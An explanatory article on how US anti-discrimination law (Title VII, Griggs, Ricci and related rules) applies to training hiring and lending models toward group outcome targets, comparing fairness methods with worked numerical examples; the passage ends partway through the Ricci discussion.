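# Legal limits on training AI models toward group-level outcome targets

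## What is a group-level outcome target, and which laws regulate process instead?

Employers, lenders, landlords and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or an apartment. A developer builds such a model by fitting it to records of past cases. The deployer, the organization that uses the model, enters facts about a new person and gets a score. Scores are often lower for one group than for another. In a 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains attributes these gaps partly to training data that reflect past discrimination or underrepresent some people, and partly to designs that give weight to irrelevant factors correlated with identity.

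A developer can set an outcome target, which is a goal for many outputs taken together rather than a rule for each one. For example, the target might be that men and women receive offers at similar rates, or that an image generator show women in half of its pictures of surgeons. A single offer or picture can't show whether the developer has met the target.

Much of American anti-discrimination law relies heavily on process-based constraints, which are legal rules about how or why someone makes an individual decision, rather than on targets for group outcomes. These rules usually forbid basing a decision on a protected trait, a characteristic such as race, sex or religion for which the law restricts different treatment. An employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman has broken such a rule even if half of that year's recruits are women.

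### One applicant pool, several targets

Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply for 200 jobs, and the groups differ in some protected trait. The employer ranks all the applicants by a model's score and makes offers to the top 200, of whom 150 come from A and 50 from B. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive offers, so the rate is 25% for A and 12.5% for B.

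The plainest outcome target is equal selection rates. In symbols, with P standing for probability and the bar for "given membership of":

P(offer | A) = P(offer | B)

A looser target uses the ratio of the two rates:

ratio = lower selection rate ÷ highest selection rate

Here the ratio is 0.125 ÷ 0.25, or 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a US agency rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of possible discrimination. If x offers go to group B and 200 − x to group A, the employer meets the rule when (x ÷ 400) ÷ ((200 − x) ÷ 600) is at least 0.8. This requires x to be at least 69.6, so group B would need at least 70 offers.

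| | Offers to A | Offers to B | Ratio | Offers moved from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 150 (25%) | 50 (12.5%) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four-fifths target | 130 (21.7%) | 70 (17.5%) | 0.81 | 20 |
| Equal selection rates | 120 (20%) | 80 (20%) | 1.00 | 30 |

The legal trouble starts in the last column, because there are only 200 offers to give and each additional offer to someone in B means one fewer for someone in A. An employer that could fund 30 more jobs could avoid this by keeping all 150 offers to A and raising B's to 80, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.8, but few selection processes have room for extra offers.

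Computer scientists have proposed many other group metrics. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, mention accuracy, calibration (whether a given score means the same thing in each group) and false positive rates. A target of equal error rates has two parts, because a model can err by passing over good candidates or by picking bad ones:

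P(offer | would do the job well, A) = P(offer | would do the job well, B)

P(offer | would do the job badly, A) = P(offer | would do the job badly, B)

An error rate can be equal across groups even when selection rates differ. Suppose that 240 of the applicants in A and 80 of those in B would do the job well, and that the unadjusted model selects 120 and 40 of them. It then finds half of the good candidates in each group, so by that measure nothing needs correcting, although the selection ratio is still 0.5. The target's other requirement, equal offer rates for weak candidates, isn't met, because 8.3% of the weak candidates in A get offers, against 3.1% in B. Moving 30 offers from A to B would equalize the selection rates, but the model would no longer find the same share of good candidates in each group unless every candidate who gained or lost an offer was weak. Whether the model needs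 fixing therefore depends on which metric the developer chooses, and the developer can't make that choice by mathematics alone.

The four-fifths rule has more official standing than the others. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission carries in its regulations (EEOC, 2024). Agencies may find adverse impact even when the ratio is above four-fifths if the gap is statistically and practically significant, and they may disregard a ratio below four-fifths that rests on small numbers. For example, if 12 people from A and 8 from B compete for four jobs and the split is three to one, the ratio is again 0.5, but moving a single offer would put group A below four-fifths instead. The 130–70 split clears four-fifths, and with 1,000 applicants chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten.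 With 10,000 applicants and the same rates, chance would almost never produce it, and a plaintiff would have a serious statistical case against an employer who had hit the target.

Chien and colleagues report that other scholars complain that machine-learning researchers rely far too heavily on the rule, as if it were the legal test. Chien and colleagues also say the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in 1971, but the agencies did not issue it until 1978. The EEOC may soon drop the rule. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the commission planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines, effective January 2027, though other agencies could go on applying them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had reached the White House for review by October 2026.

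### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers sort discrimination claims into two types. The first, disparate treatment, is intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal employment discrimination statute (codified in *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*), makes it unlawful to refuse to hire "any individual" because of that individual's race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The plaintiff has to prove the motive, although a court can sometimes infer it from the difference in treatment. Under a provision Congress added in 1991, it is enough that the trait was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part.

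Disparate impact concerns facially neutral practices, which neither mention a protected trait nor use one when applied. Such a practice is unlawful if it burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on written aptitude tests for jobs it had previously reserved for white employees. White applicants met these requirements far more often, which the Court attributed to the inferior education Black workers had received in segregated schools. Yet employees who had never met the requirements were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The company had adopted the requirements without meaningful study, because it generally felt they would improve the workforce.

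The lower court had found no intention to discriminate. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous Court, left that finding alone but ruled against the company because Title VII also covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer could show business necessity. *Griggs* required employers to remove barriers unrelated to the work, but it did not require equal totals for each group. Burger wrote that Congress had outlawed "[d]iscriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority", and that it had not told employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their origins.

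In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reduced employers' burden to producing some evidence of a business justification and left the burden of persuading the court with the plaintiff. Congress reversed that in 1991 and wrote a three-step test into Title VII, at section 2000e-2(k).

1. The plaintiff must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of a protected trait.
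2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. On this point Congress told courts to use the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*.

A rejected applicant from group B who sues over the 150–50 split has strong statistical evidence at the first step, since chance would almost never produce a gap between 25% and 12.5% in a pool of 1,000. The employer will contest the comparison. Bains explains that courts compare the people selected with those who were qualified and available, not with the population at large. On the figures assumed above, group B supplies a quarter of the people who would do the job well and receives a quarter of the offers, so her case depends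 heavily on who counts as qualified. She must also identify the practice that causes the disparity, although she may challenge the whole process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". That exception could matter a lot for a model whose inputs interact in ways nobody can separate.

At the second step, the employer needs evidence that the scores predict performance in this job. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks this question applies easily to AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she says the question is whether the screening device measures what the job requires. If it does, and the plaintiff cannot find a workable alternative with a smaller gap, the employer wins and the 150–50 split stands.

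A disparity between groups starts a disparate impact inquiry, but liability depends on whether the employer can justify the practice behind it, so disparate impact is not itself an outcome target. Under section 2000e-2(j), nothing in Title VII requires an employer to grant preferential treatment because of an imbalance in its workforce. Subsection (l) forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or to use different cutoff scores, on the basis of a protected trait. Business necessity can justify a neutral practice, but it is no defense to a claim of intentional discrimination. An employer can therefore be liable either for leaving a gap it cannot justify or for closing one in a forbidden way. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

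### Two readings of equality

The two doctrines reflect an older disagreement about what equality before the law is for. Chien and colleagues use the standard labels for the two sides, anti-classification and anti-subordination. The anti-classification view is that the law should not sort people by a protected trait at all, whoever benefits. Supporters of anti-subordination see the wrong as keeping a disadvantaged group down, and think the law should work to undo that, taking the trait into account if necessary.

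The two readings lead to different conclusions about the example. Someone who holds the anti-classification view looks at whether group membership entered into the decision about each applicant. If the unadjusted model never used it, the 150–50 split is unobjectionable, and the 120–80 split is suspect if anyone used the trait to produce it. Someone who holds the anti-subordination view looks at why group B does worse. If the cause is worse schools or biased appraisals by past managers, a model that reproduces the pattern is part of the problem, and leaving it unadjusted is hardly neutral.

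Neither reading has fully won in American law. Title VII bans different cutoffs for different groups, which fits the first reading, but it also has a disparate-impact test, which draws at least some of its appeal from the second. One can also defend the impact test on anti-classification grounds, as a way to catch hidden intent or arbitrary hurdles. People who accept the test for that reason will be much less willing to let an employer aim at group totals.

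Disparate treatment and disparate impact have more complex meanings in law than computer scientists often give them. Chien and colleagues observe that technical papers often equate disparate treatment with using the protected variable and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. But a developer can delete the variable and still discriminate intentionally through a proxy, such as a postcode chosen because it tracks race, and an unequal outcome with a sound justification is lawful.

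### Who must obey which rule

Different rules can apply to the same model depending on who uses it and for what. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee restrains only governments, but Congress has extended similar duties to private parties by statute, field by field.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main traits | Liability for effects without intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Protection Clause | State and local governments (the Fifth Amendment does the same for the federal government) | Race and sex, among others | No |
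| Title VI | Recipients of federal funds | Race, color, national origin | Only through agency rules |
| Title VII | Employers with 15 or more employees, employment agencies, unions | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, in the statute |
| Section 1981 | Anyone making or enforcing contracts, public or private | Race | No |
| Fair Housing Act | Sellers, landlords, lenders and others in housing | Race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
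| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and some others | In dispute |

Federal agencies have been withdrawing support for the effects rules in the right-hand column. The Justice Department repealed its Title VI effects rules in December 2025, and the Education Department dropped its rule for schools the following July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation as of July 21, 2026, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig thought it unclear whether courts would accept the bureau's reading, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Title VII's effects rule is more secure because Congress enacted it and only Congress can repeal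 it. The bans on intentional discrimination in all six rows remain in place, and these are the bans that an outcome target could violate.

Most of these rules apply to the party that hires, lends or rents out housing, which is usually the deployer. They may or may not cover a developer that sells a scoring tool. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants have sued the maker of a screening tool directly.

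### Moving totals and treating individuals

Different processes can produce the same totals. Suppose two employers each shift 30 offers from group A to group B, going from 150–50 to 120–80. One keeps its model and lowers the cutoff score for group B, which is called a group-specific threshold. The other finds that its model penalizes gaps in employment history, which are unrelated to job performance and more common in group B, so it drops that factor for everyone. Lowering the cutoff looks like what Congress banned in subsection (l), while dropping the factor looks like what the Court required of the power company in *Griggs*.

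Training toward an outcome target falls somewhere between these two. The developer checks the group totals while building the model and adjusts it until they meet the target, yet the finished model may apply one formula to every applicant and never receive the trait as an input. An applicant in group A who had an offer under the old model but has none under the new one can argue that she lost it because the developer wanted fewer offers to go to people like her. The employer can reply that nobody looked at her group when scoring her, that everyone faced the same formula, and that she never had a right to the ranking the old model gave her. Both arguments are accurate as far as they go, so the legality of outcome targets depends on whether a court decides that changing the totals means treating individuals differently because of the trait.

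## How do training methods move a model toward a group target, and where do they use the protected trait?

A developer who wants to move the 150–50 split can change the training data, change how the model learns from them, or change how the finished model's scores turn into offers. Computer scientists call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing, and *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, uses the same division. All of these methods require knowing or estimating people's groups at some stage. Most require it only for the people in the training records, so the finished model can score a new applicant without being given her group.

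Deleting the trait from the data is simpler, but proxies often keep the gap in place. A proxy can be a single feature, such as a postcode, but *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) also describes complex proxies, which are sets of features that track the trait together. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) point out in *Reranking individuals* that a developer can hardly delete every proxy. Almost any feature may correlate with the trait to some extent, and some that correlate strongly, such as education, may be legitimate grounds for hiring. Many of the training methods below rely on those correlations to close the gap.

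### Changing the training data

Suppose the employer trains its model on the records of 1,000 past employees, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, of whom 240 and 80 did the job well. A model that fits these records closely will tend to score group B lower. Reweighting makes some records count for more than others. A common formula is:

weight = P(group) × P(result) ÷ P(group and result)

Here the result is good or poor performance. A good performer in B gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.32 ÷ 0.08, or 1.6, while a good performer in A gets 0.8. Poor performers get 0.85 in B and 1.13 in A. After weighting, the share of good performers is 32% in both groups. Resampling has a similar effect, but the developer copies or drops records instead of weighting them.

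A more drastic method changes the results. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called massaging. The developer trains an ordinary model, then uses its scores to find the most promising poor performers in the disadvantaged group and relabels them as good. The developer also relabels the least promising good performers in the other group as poor. In the example, 48 changes in each direction would bring both groups to 32%, and 96 labels would then contradict the employer's records.

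In all three versions the developer uses the trait to prepare the data, and the finished model never receives it. Balanced data don't guarantee balanced offers. Group B might end up with 55 offers or with 75, and the developer finds out only by running the model. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of resampling on 2,501 applicants for jobs in a US service industry. The company had passed 60% of white applicants and 43% of the others to the next stage, a ratio of 0.72. The researchers added real or synthetic minority applicants to the training data to even out or reverse that ratio, and trained and tested 9,702 models. The models' own decisions became only slightly more even, and slightly less accurate.

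### Adding a penalty to the training objective

Training ordinarily means searching for the model with the lowest loss, a number that measures how far its predictions lie from the records. A fairness constraint adds a second number to the search. In the version that Lohaus and colleagues studied, the developer looks for the model that minimizes:

prediction loss + λ × (average score in A − average score in B)²

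The weight λ (lambda) sets how much predictive accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. At zero, the penalty has no effect. The formula uses average scores between 0 and 1 instead of selection rates because a selection rate changes only when someone's score crosses the cutoff, which gives the training algorithm no gradual slope to follow.

Because the penalty squares the gap, it shrinks faster than the gap does. If the formula uses the selection rates themselves, the 150–50 split has a gap of 12.5 percentage points and a penalty of 0.0156 × λ. At 130–70 the gap is a third as large and the penalty a ninth, so closing the rest of the gap takes a much larger λ. The developer usually has to retrain the model for each value of λ, and may never reach the target. When Lohaus and colleagues sought an 80% cut in the gap, the penalty method achieved it on one of eight image-classification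 tasks.

The developer needs the trait to calculate the two averages in training but doesn't give it to the finished model. The model must therefore close the gap using other features. Zhang and colleagues proved what the best possible score looks like when an employer wants the strongest recruits subject to a minimum selection ratio:

score = expected performance + λ × P(member of B, given the other features)

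Here λ is the size of a bonus for resembling group B. Suppose it is 0.1. An applicant in B has an expected performance of 0.60, but her history is typical of group A, so her estimated chance of belonging to B, based on her features, is only 10%. She scores 0.61. An applicant in A has an expected performance of 0.56, but his history is typical of B, so his estimated chance is 80%. He scores 0.64 and ranks above her, although the employer set the target to help her group.

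### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict each person's group from the first model's scores or internal calculations. The developer trains the first model to predict performance well and to make the adversary predict badly:

prediction loss − α × adversary's loss

The weight α works the same way as λ. In the 150–50 split, 75% of the people with offers belong to A, against 56% of those without, so offers help predict group. At 120–80 both figures are 60%, the same as A's share of the pool, so an adversary that sees only the offers can't use them to predict group any better. The developer uses the trait to train the adversary and can discard the adversary afterwards, so the deployer doesn't need the trait.

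Lohaus and colleagues distinguished these methods from penalties and relabelling by their aim of removing group information from the model altogether. They expected this to reduce hidden use of the trait but didn't test it, and they left open whether the information survives in a network's earlier layers. They noted that such methods typically lose more accuracy.

### Setting a separate cutoff for each group

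Group-specific thresholds let the developer leave the model unchanged. The employer ranks each group separately and makes offers to the top 120 in A and the top 80 in B. If the common cutoff was 70 points, the new cutoffs might be 73 for A and 64 for B. The employer must know every applicant's protected trait when it makes decisions, but nobody in B loses an offer and the order within each group stays the same.

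Goethals and colleagues describe another post-processing method that equalizes error rates by randomly changing decisions within each group, so a strong candidate can lose her offer by chance. A deployer that doesn't record the protected trait might estimate it from other data. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which a model is even across the estimated groups but uneven across the real ones.

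Singh, Kalita and Singh (*Operationalizing Fairness*, 2026) use one cutoff for everybody because they read American employment and credit law as forbidding separate ones. They choose the cutoff by weighing missed cases, false alarms and group differences, but never let the number selected exceed a fixed capacity. That capacity alone determined the cutoff in over 80% of the configurations they tested. It would always do so in the 1,000-applicant example, because only one common cutoff on a given model produces exactly 200 offers, and that cutoff gives the 150–50 split. To change that split, an employer with a fixed number of jobs has to change the scores or treat the groups' scores differently.

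### The case against hiding the trait after training

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley challenged many researchers' belief that a model which never receives the trait at decision time could not commit disparate treatment. They called methods that use the trait only during training "disparate learning processes".

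Their main theoretical result is that, for a fixed number of offers to each group (say 120 and 80), predictions are most accurate when the offers within each group go to the people most likely to succeed, which means using a separate cutoff for each group. A training-only model with the same totals must either choose the same people or be less accurate. The result holds for targets on the difference or the ratio between selection rates, and when the number of offers is limited. It assumes that the developer knows everyone's true chance of success, which no real developer does.

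Lipton and colleagues also showed that hiding the trait from a model doesn't always stop the model from using it. If the other features reveal a person's group exactly, a sufficiently flexible model can infer the group and reproduce any rule that uses the trait openly. They thought the law should find such a model no less suspect than the open rule.

When the features only partly reveal a person's group, the model favors people with traits typical of the group the target is meant to help. Researchers showed this by simulating 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and five for women. Women also had longer hair, but hair length had not affected hiring. An ordinary model was 96% accurate and hired women at 26% of the men's rate. A method that used gender only during training raised that figure to 105%, but accuracy fell to 74%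 because the model had begun to favor long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have had, and some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

The researchers acknowledged that no sensible employer would use hair length in a hiring model, so they turned to real applications from about 9,000 people to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The remaining features, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only a little better than guessing. Even so, the training-only method moved 43 people from admission to rejection, including five women, whose profiles were all more typical of male applicants.

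On the same data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The training-only method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percent. The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. At the training-only method's accuracy, separate cutoffs brought the ratio to about 100% on four of them, while the training-only method did so on one. On a set of credit records, the training-only method made both the ratio and the accuracy worse.

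The experiments used a single training-only method that relies on approximations, so the size of these differences may not carry over to other methods. The movement of individuals is more likely to carry over, because it results from training a model to change group totals through features that track group imperfectly. Sina Fazelpour and Lipton later gave a more realistic example in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020). A model for computer science admissions can even out the totals by favoring applicants in human-computer interaction over those in machine learning, because more women have chosen human-computer interaction. A woman who applies to work on machine learning is then at a disadvantage because of her field's gender balance.

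### What later tests added

Lohaus and colleagues looked for the same behavior inside neural networks. They trained networks to label photographs of celebrities, for instance as smiling or attractive, with a penalty that reduced the gap between groups such as men and women. In 71 of 72 experiments, the protected trait became easier to read from the network's last layer as the penalty's weight λ rose, and in one case gender could be recovered with 98% accuracy. The researchers then built a model that closely reproduced a network's decisions but had a separate term for its estimate of the person's group. Replacing that estimate with one typical of the other group changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining the network from a different random start changed roughly 7%.

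They concluded that such networks treat people differently because of the trait and are likely to be unlawful in many American settings. Their legal conclusion assumes that courts will give more weight to how a system behaves than to how the developer built it. The factual evidence is also limited, because a face reveals gender far better than most job applications do. Where the penalty barely changed the gap, few decisions depended on the estimated group.

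Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation closer to hiring, in which Black and white applicants had scores for cognitive ability, integrity and three other predictors. In one typical setting, once the required selection ratio reached 0.7, more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected lost their places. At that rate, about ten of the 50 people in group B with offers would lose them, even though the group's total number of offers rose.

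Goethals and colleagues measured how far different methods reorder people, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and −1 a complete reversal. On census income data, adversarial training scored 0.73 and a method that rewrites the input data scored 0.32. One in-processing method scored −0.76 on law school data. Separate cutoffs score 1 by construction. Reordering is sometimes appropriate. For example, if past managers underrated mothers more than other women, a good correction should move mothers up among the women. Goethals and colleagues argue that unless there is such bias within a group, a developer has no practical reason to prefer these methods to separate cutoffs. They don't consider the law, which gives American employers an obvious reason to prefer them.

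*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes a test for whether a model that meets a group target still treats the groups differently. An auditor measures how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If the predictions beat chance, the first model treats the groups differently under the paper's definition, even when selection rates are equal. This standard is demanding because a model that uses work experience could fail it wherever men have more experience, whether or not anyone adjusted the model.

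### Why one model can't meet every target

The choice of target matters as much as the choice of method, because several targets conflict whenever the groups have different base rates (the share of people in a group who would do the job well). The base rate is 40% in A and 20% in B. The table compares three ways to make the 200 offers. The second row assumes that 21 of the 30 people in A who lose offers would have done the job well, and that 15 of the 30 people in B who gain offers would do it well.

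| | Offers (A, B) | Good candidates who get offers (A, B) | Weak candidates who get offers (A, B) | Offers that go to good candidates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 150, 50 | 50%, 50% | 8.3%, 3.1% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal selection rates | 120, 80 | 41%, 69% | 5.8%, 7.8% | 83%, 69% |
| Nearly equal error rates | 139, 61 | 47%, 46% | 7.5%, 7.5% | 81%, 61% |

Besides finding half the good candidates in each group, the unadjusted model gives an offer the same meaning in both, an 80% chance of good work. The rates for weak candidates then have to differ, because of how the quantities fit together:

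share of weak candidates selected = (good ÷ weak in the group) × (weak ÷ good among offers) × share of good candidates selected

The share of weak candidates selected is (240 ÷ 360) × (30 ÷ 120) × 0.5, or 8.3%, for A and (80 ÷ 320) × (10 ÷ 40) × 0.5, or 3.1%, for B. The last two factors are the same for both groups, but the first, the ratio of good to weak candidates, is not, so the results differ. They can match only if the groups have equal base rates, or if the model never selects a weak candidate or never selects a good one.

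Equalizing the errors can have odd results, as the bottom row shows. The employer makes 11 more offers to group B than before, but the group's good candidates get three fewer and its weak ones get 14 more. The selection ratio is still only 0.66, below the four-fifths threshold.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, credit the general impossibility results to Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and Chouldechova in 2017, and add a measure of how much unfairness must remain. It applies to scores that are right on average, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 do well:

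miscalibration within groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × [P(B | good) − P(B | weak)]

Miscalibration means that people with the same score do better in one group than in the other. Imbalance means that equally good people get different scores in different groups. Both terms are weighted sums, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. In the example, group B makes up 25% of the good candidates and 47% of the weak ones, so the bracket is −0.22. If the mean squared error is 0.15, the left side must total −0.033. Reducing the error to 0.10 brings that total to −0.022. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only move unfairness from one term to the other, and one that raises the error moves the total further from zero.

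Greater accuracy won't equalize selection rates, though. A perfect model that picked 200 of the 320 good candidates at random would, on average, make 150 offers to group A and 50 to group B.

### How much accuracy a target costs

In the second row of the table, 154 of the 200 offers go to good candidates, compared with 160 before. The loss is six because 30 offers move from people with a 70% success rate to people with a 50% success rate (30 × 0.20 = 6). A target causes little loss when few offers move or when the people on either side of the cutoff have similar success rates.

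Some studies find substantial losses in predictive performance. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) evaluates 17 methods on eight decision tasks. Predictive performance fell significantly in 53% of the scenarios, while fairness improved significantly in 46%. Both got worse in a quarter of the scenarios. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between scores and job performance fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required selection ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

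Other studies find almost no loss of accuracy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) covers mental health outreach in Kansas, housing inspections in California, school dropout in El Salvador and an online charity for classrooms. In the Kansas program, which could reach 500 people at a time, the unadjusted models identified white people in need at a rate 40 to 100% higher than Black people in need. Adjustment brought the rates close to equal, and in all four settings the share of selections that were correct changed by less than one percentage point. However, the adjustment used a separate cutoff for each group, so these results are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost with methods that withhold the trait from the deployer.

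Evidence from hiring is more directly useful. Rottman et al. (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, which the interview-software vendor HireVue hosts on its website, added a group-difference penalty to models that score recorded video interviews. Group differences fell, and the scores predicted as well as before. Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*, tested the same technique in simulations and on six real assessments, and often found similar predictive power with less adverse impact. An employer with many overlapping test questions may have several mixtures of them that predict about equally well, which would leave room to shrink the gap with little loss of predictive power before the losses that Zhang and colleagues describe begin.

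*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports an experiment with more than 11,000 trained models, in which adjusting the most accurate one after training could match all the best available combinations of accuracy and equal error rates. If so, the technical results favor adjusting a model after training, and the main reason to build the target into training is legal.

All these figures measure accuracy against past records, which may be wrong. Suppose managers underrated group B, and 160 of its 400 members did the job well instead of the recorded 80. The base rates would then be equal, and a model that scored worse against the records might choose better workers. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) showed that a fairness constraint can correct for such bias. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023)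 extended the result to many more kinds of data, provided that the most accurate model on unbiased data is itself fair and that the bias stays within certain limits. An employer can't confirm either condition from the biased records alone, so it needs outside evidence about how the managers made their ratings.

### The facts that separate the methods

A court will probably want to know who used the trait, when, and what happened to particular applicants as a result.

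| Method | Trait used to build the system? | Trait needed for each new applicant? | Same formula and cutoff for everyone? | Order within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, resampling, relabelling | Yes, to alter the data | No | Yes | Can change |
| Fairness constraint | Yes, to calculate the penalty | No | Yes | Can change |
| Adversarial training | Yes, to train the adversary | No | Yes | Can change |
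| Group-specific thresholds | Yes, to set the cutoffs | Yes, recorded or estimated | No | Stays the same if the trait is recorded |

The methods in the first three rows look alike in the table, but the finished models may differ in whether they reconstruct the trait from other features. An expert would have to test for that. Developers also leave different records of their purpose, depending on the method. A penalty leaves a line of code with a number attached, and relabelling leaves two versions of the same person's record. A developer who trains several ordinary models and keeps the one with the smallest gap uses the trait only to compare them.

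Separate cutoffs also let the employer easily list the 30 people in A who would have had offers under the common cutoff. If it changed the training instead, it would have to run the old model on the same applicants and compare the results, and some differences would be unrelated to the target. Retraining alone changed about 7% of decisions in Lohaus and colleagues' photograph experiments. In a pool of 1,000, that would be 70 people. Moving from 150–50 to 120–80 with separate cutoffs changes the results of only 60, the 30 in A who lose offers and the 30 in B who gain them.

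## When may an employer change a selection process because of its racial results?

In late 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. White candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic candidates, and the city threw out the results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that New Haven had committed disparate treatment. An employer that changes a model after looking at its group totals is in a similar position, and how similar depends largely on when it makes the change.

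### The New Haven exams

New Haven had paid a contractor $100,000 to write the exams. The contractor's staff interviewed serving officers, rode along with them on duty, and took the written questions from sources the fire chief had approved. They surveyed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters about the jobs to avoid unintentionally favoring white candidates. Two of the three assessors on each oral exam panel were minorities. Under the union contract, the written exam counted for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%.

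| Exam and group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant, white | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | |
| Lieutenant, Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Captain, white | 25 | 16 | 64% | |
| Captain, Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain, Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers on the list. With eight vacancies for lieutenant and seven for captain, 19 people were eligible for immediate promotion. Seventeen were white, two were Hispanic and none were Black.

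Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The civil service board had seen the candidates' races and scores but not their names. It split two to two, so the results never took effect. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued. The city replied that promoting people based on the results would have exposed it to a disparate impact claim.

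The trial judge sided with the city, reasoning that wanting to avoid a test with a racially uneven effect is not the same as intending to discriminate. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the Supreme Court majority, concluded that however benevolent its aim, the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white. It had therefore acted because of race and needed a legal justification.

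### A strong basis in evidence

The firefighters argued that fear of disparate impact liability could never justify a race-based decision, or could justify one only if the employer was actually breaking the law. Kennedy thought the first rule ignored Congress's decision to prohibit disparate impact as well as disparate treatment, and the second would nearly end voluntary compliance. The city argued that a good-faith belief that it would otherwise break the law should be enough. He rejected that too, because employers would then drop lawful tests at the first sign of a disparity, which would amount to a quota system.

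The Court instead borrowed a standard from its constitutional cases. Before taking race-based action to avoid a disparate impact, an employer must have a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, later explained in *United States v. Brennan* (2011) that the employer needs more than speculation or a fear of being sued, but less evidence than a plaintiff would need to win the disparate impact case.

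New Haven's ratios were all far below four-fifths. Kennedy agreed that these were enough to start a disparate impact case and that the city had to look hard at the exams. But the city would have lost such a case only if the exams were unrelated to the jobs, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. On the first point, the contractor was ready to supply a report on the exams' validity, but the city never asked for it. The one outside witness with firefighting experience, a retired fire captain, had read the exams and found the questions relevant.

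The city suggested three alternatives:

- **Different weights.** Counting the written exam for 30% and the oral exam for 70% would have let the city consider three Black candidates for the open posts. The city had no evidence that those weights would identify qualified officers equally well.
- **Banding.** This means treating scores that round to the same whole number as ties. It would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible, but Kennedy said that adopting it after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have been an illegal adjustment of scores.
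- **An assessment center.** Candidates would have acted out situations from the job. The evidence for this came from brief remarks by a consultant who competed with the contractor, and who also suggested that the board use the existing list.

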